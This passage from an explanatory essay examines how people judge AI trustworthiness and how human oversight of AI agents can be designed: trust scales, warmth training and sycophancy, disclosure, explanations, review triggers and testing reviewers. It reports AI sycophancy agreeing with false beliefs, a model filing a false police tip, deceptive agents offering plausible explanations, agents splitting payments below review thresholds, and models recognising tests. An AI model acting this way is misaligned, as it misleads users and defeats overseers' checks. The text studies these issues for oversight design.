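It is less clear how well people separate these qualities in practice. Ninety-two people sorted 41 trust-related words into two to six groups, and about three-quarters used at least four groups. Many labelled one group "caring" or "kind". But when people rate a particular robot or person, scores on the five scales often correlate above 0.50 and usually reduce to two factors, performance and morality. Malle and Ullman say the measure needs further validation.

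Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* tested an earlier version, without the benevolence items, on 759 people. Each participant read about a robot, such as an airport security officer, and rated it before and after learning that its behaviour had changed. Ratings on the two performance scales moved together, as did ratings on the two moral scales. But news about the robot's ethics also changed ratings of its performance, and news about its reliability changed ratings of its morality. This can be reasonable, since a security robot that ignores procedures is also doing its job badly.

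Benevolence is even harder to separate from integrity. On a different questionnaire, used in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), ratings of an AI's benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966. A questionnaire like that could hardly distinguish an airline customer who thinks the agent cares about her from one who thinks it follows the rules. But Mao and colleagues cite earlier work in which social cues in an interface affected perceived benevolence without corresponding changes in perceived ability or integrity.

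The scale in *Mortal vs. Machine* measures whether people think a robot weighs priorities as they would. It leaves out benevolence on the grounds that current robots can't have genuine good will and that questions about it lead many people to drop out. People can judge a robot's priorities without assuming it has feelings, but their answers won't show whether they suspect malice.

### Why friendliness is poor evidence of good will

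Training a capable AI to seem friendlier can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026; first released in 2025) reports this finding for five language models from 2024. The researchers had a model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies with more empathy and validation but the same content, then trained the five models on the rewritten replies. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer positive intent, which is close to perceived benevolence.

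The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who was feeling down said he thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected him, while the warm one sympathised and agreed.

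Training itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because three models trained on blunt, neutral versions of the same replies did about as well as before or better. The warm models also kept nearly all of their general ability, though the smallest model scored lower on one knowledge test. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects. Newer models may avoid the trade-off, but a user can't tell from a model's tone whether it does.

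A friendly tone is weak evidence of benevolence because a developer can add it to almost any system, whatever its purpose. Suppose an assistant that serves its users' interests sounds friendly in 90% of conversations, and one designed mainly to keep them talking does so in 95%. A friendly reply is then very slight evidence that a user is talking to the second assistant. If the first assistant corrects a user's mistake 70% of the time and the second does so 20% of the time, a single correction multiplies the odds that the user is talking to the first by 3.5. Willingness to say something unwelcome is much better evidence of benevolence than a friendly tone, although it usually feels less kind.

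In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed with GPT-4o a real conflict from their own lives. One version of the model had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, and another had instructions to treat them as unjustified. On Malle and Ullman's scale, people rated the approving version 8% higher for performance trust and 9% higher for moral trust. Those who had talked to it were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

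The other version was instructed to disapprove, so this result shows that people trust approval more than criticism. It doesn't show that they trust approval more than balanced advice. Both scores also rose together, as a halo effect would predict, which shows a limit of using separate scales. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the benevolence items as "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill". Someone could easily tick "kind" and "considerate" because an AI is polite.

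Making the AI sound colder doesn't solve the problem either. In a related experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery distorted people's judgment about as much in a neutral, machine-like style as in a warm one. An overseer can't detect flattery from the AI's style, so she has to check whether it ever disagrees with her when she is wrong.

### Telling people that an AI is superhuman

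Developers could also tell people plainly how capable a system is. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, studied this in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which an AI can act far faster than a person. Most of the players in the study were personas, invented players with set skill levels and habits of thought, whose reactions were generated by a version of Google's Gemini. The other 32 were real people. The table gives average ratings of the AI's fairness, from 1 to 5.

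| Players | AI's superhuman ability not disclosed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Novice and intermediate personas | 1.85 | 3.65 |
| Expert personas | 1.55 | 3.45 |
| Real novices | 3.50 | 2.20 |
| Real intermediates | 4.25 | 2.67 |
| Real experts | 3.75 | 3.00 |

Disclosure made the AI seem fairer to the personas and less fair to real players at every level of skill. The comparison is rough, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the personas' undisclosed opponent was superhuman or only human-level. Still, the difference is a good reason not to treat the personas' reactions as findings about people. The results from real players are also inconclusive, because Chua and colleagues split them across three skill levels and three conditions, leaving only a handful of people in each average.

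The study is more useful as a source of hypotheses. Real novices and experts trusted the AI more when they knew it was superhuman (4.80 against 3.50 for novices), while intermediates trusted it less. Trust here meant wanting a rematch or relying on the AI's advice. Telling people that an AI is superhuman might therefore make some of them rely on it more even as they come to think it less fair. Chua and colleagues also report that experts who learned of the AI's abilities treated it as unbeatable and tried to prolong the game instead of trying to win. An overseer who hears that a system is superhuman might similarly stop looking for its mistakes.

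More specific information would probably be safer. A travel company could tell its staff that an agent gets 1% of simple bookings wrong and 12% of those that involve several airlines. Staff would then know which bookings to check most carefully, without being told anything about the agent's motives. This is a proposal, and people may not take much notice of such information, since in Mao and colleagues' experiment, seeing extra functions did little to change how intelligent or benevolent an assistant seemed.

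Telling people that advice comes from an AI has done little to protect them from flattery. Cheng and colleagues told some of 801 participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Flattery affected the two groups' judgments about equally.

### Explanations and active checking

If an agent explains why it took an odd step, its overseer shouldn't have to guess. But in the studies that Romeo and Conti review, explanations often make users more accepting of a system without making their decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI.

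Reading an AI's explanations may make an overseer more willing to approve its actions without making the overseer better at telling good actions from bad, unless bad actions come with visibly worse explanations. One likely reason is that an explanation shares the mistakes of the system that produced it. An agent that misreads an email and books a hotel for the wrong week will explain that it chose the week in the email. A deceptive agent could give an equally plausible explanation.

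Comparing the booking with the email would catch the error whatever the agent's motive. Romeo and Conti report that people become less complacent about an AI's wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verifying them, and propose designing explanations to prompt such checks. For example, the agent could show the date in the email next to the booking date so that the user can see whether they match.

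The main drawback is the time required. A reviewer who has an hour for 120 actions can spend 30 seconds on each. If she checks only 12, she can spend five minutes on each, but then she has to choose the right 12.

### Choosing what to check by its stakes

A reviewer who relies on her impressions will probably check the agent that seems cunning and skip the one that seems kind. An organisation could decide in advance which actions need review, such as payments above a set amount, deletions without a backup, and messages or forms that reach outsiders. The rule about forms would have flagged the false police tip in Philadelphia, whatever anyone thought of the model's character. It also fits the earlier calculation about when to intervene, in which a large enough potential loss justifies stopping an action that is probably harmless.

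No study cited here tests such triggers on AI agents, and they could fail in several ways. An agent might split a large payment into small ones because that gets the task done. Minor harms below the threshold could add up. If the rule flags too many actions, reviewers will start approving them out of habit, as the testers of Claude Code did. Checking a random sample of low-stakes actions would help catch split payments and minor harms, but it would also give reviewers more to check.

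### Building in distrust of the overseer

A rule about what to review still depends on the reviewer. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He borrows from democratic theory the idea that elections, courts and the separation of powers make governments more trustworthy because they don't rely on officials behaving well. He proposes six principles for applying this idea to oversight, mainly in public bodies.

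| Principle | What it could involve | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that overseers can do the job | Goals such as fairness lack an agreed measure |
| Periodical mandates | Rotating the auditors | Auditors have less time to build expertise |
| Collective decisions | Several people deciding together | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
| Limited competence of institutions | Oversight bodies that check one another | Power may pass to a less able body |
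| Justiciability and accountability | Complaints, appeals and perhaps liability | Overseers who fear blame may not override the AI |
| Transparency | Publishing how well overseers perform | The public has to be able to understand it |

The difficulty with accountability comes from cases that the European Data Protection Supervisor collected, and the other difficulties come from Laux. His principles are untested arguments about good design. They address overseers' skill and incentives, not what overseers believe about an AI's intentions. They could still limit the damage from such beliefs, because an overseer who has to justify her decisions to others can't rely on a feeling that the system has hidden motives.

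The EU requires two people to confirm a biometric match. Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgments, and that a rule meant to improve competence should add a third. Suppose three reviewers work independently and the majority decides. If each catches 80% of harmful actions, the majority catches about 90%. But if each catches only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the majority catches about 5%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. Letting any one of the three stop an action would raise that to just over 35%, but it would also cause more false alarms. An organisation needs to know how good its reviewers are before it can choose sensibly between these rules.

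### Test cases for reviewers

Laux wants organisations to test overseers' performance and publish the results. A test could mix actions already known to be harmful or harmless into a reviewer's ordinary work, then measure how often she misses the harmful ones and how often she raises false alarms about the harmless ones. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands measured only misses, and ordinary records seldom reveal false alarms.

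An organisation could also show reviewers the same harmless action, telling some that an older system took it and others that a newer, more capable one did. If reviewers stop the action more often when they believe the newer system took it, they are reacting to the system's reputation rather than to the action.

Scoring a reviewer reliably takes many cases. If she misses 4 of 20 harmful test actions, her true miss rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. If she misses 20 of 100, the range narrows to 13% to 29%. Small teams may therefore have to combine their reviewers' results, which would hide differences between individuals.

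The planted actions must also be unable to do real damage. They can distort the behaviour they are meant to measure. If one action in 20 is a planted harmful action, when the natural rate of such actions is one in 1,000, reviewers will come to expect trouble and will probably catch more problems and raise more false alarms. They may also learn to recognise the tests, as AI models do, and then their scores will only measure how carefully they work when they know they are being tested.
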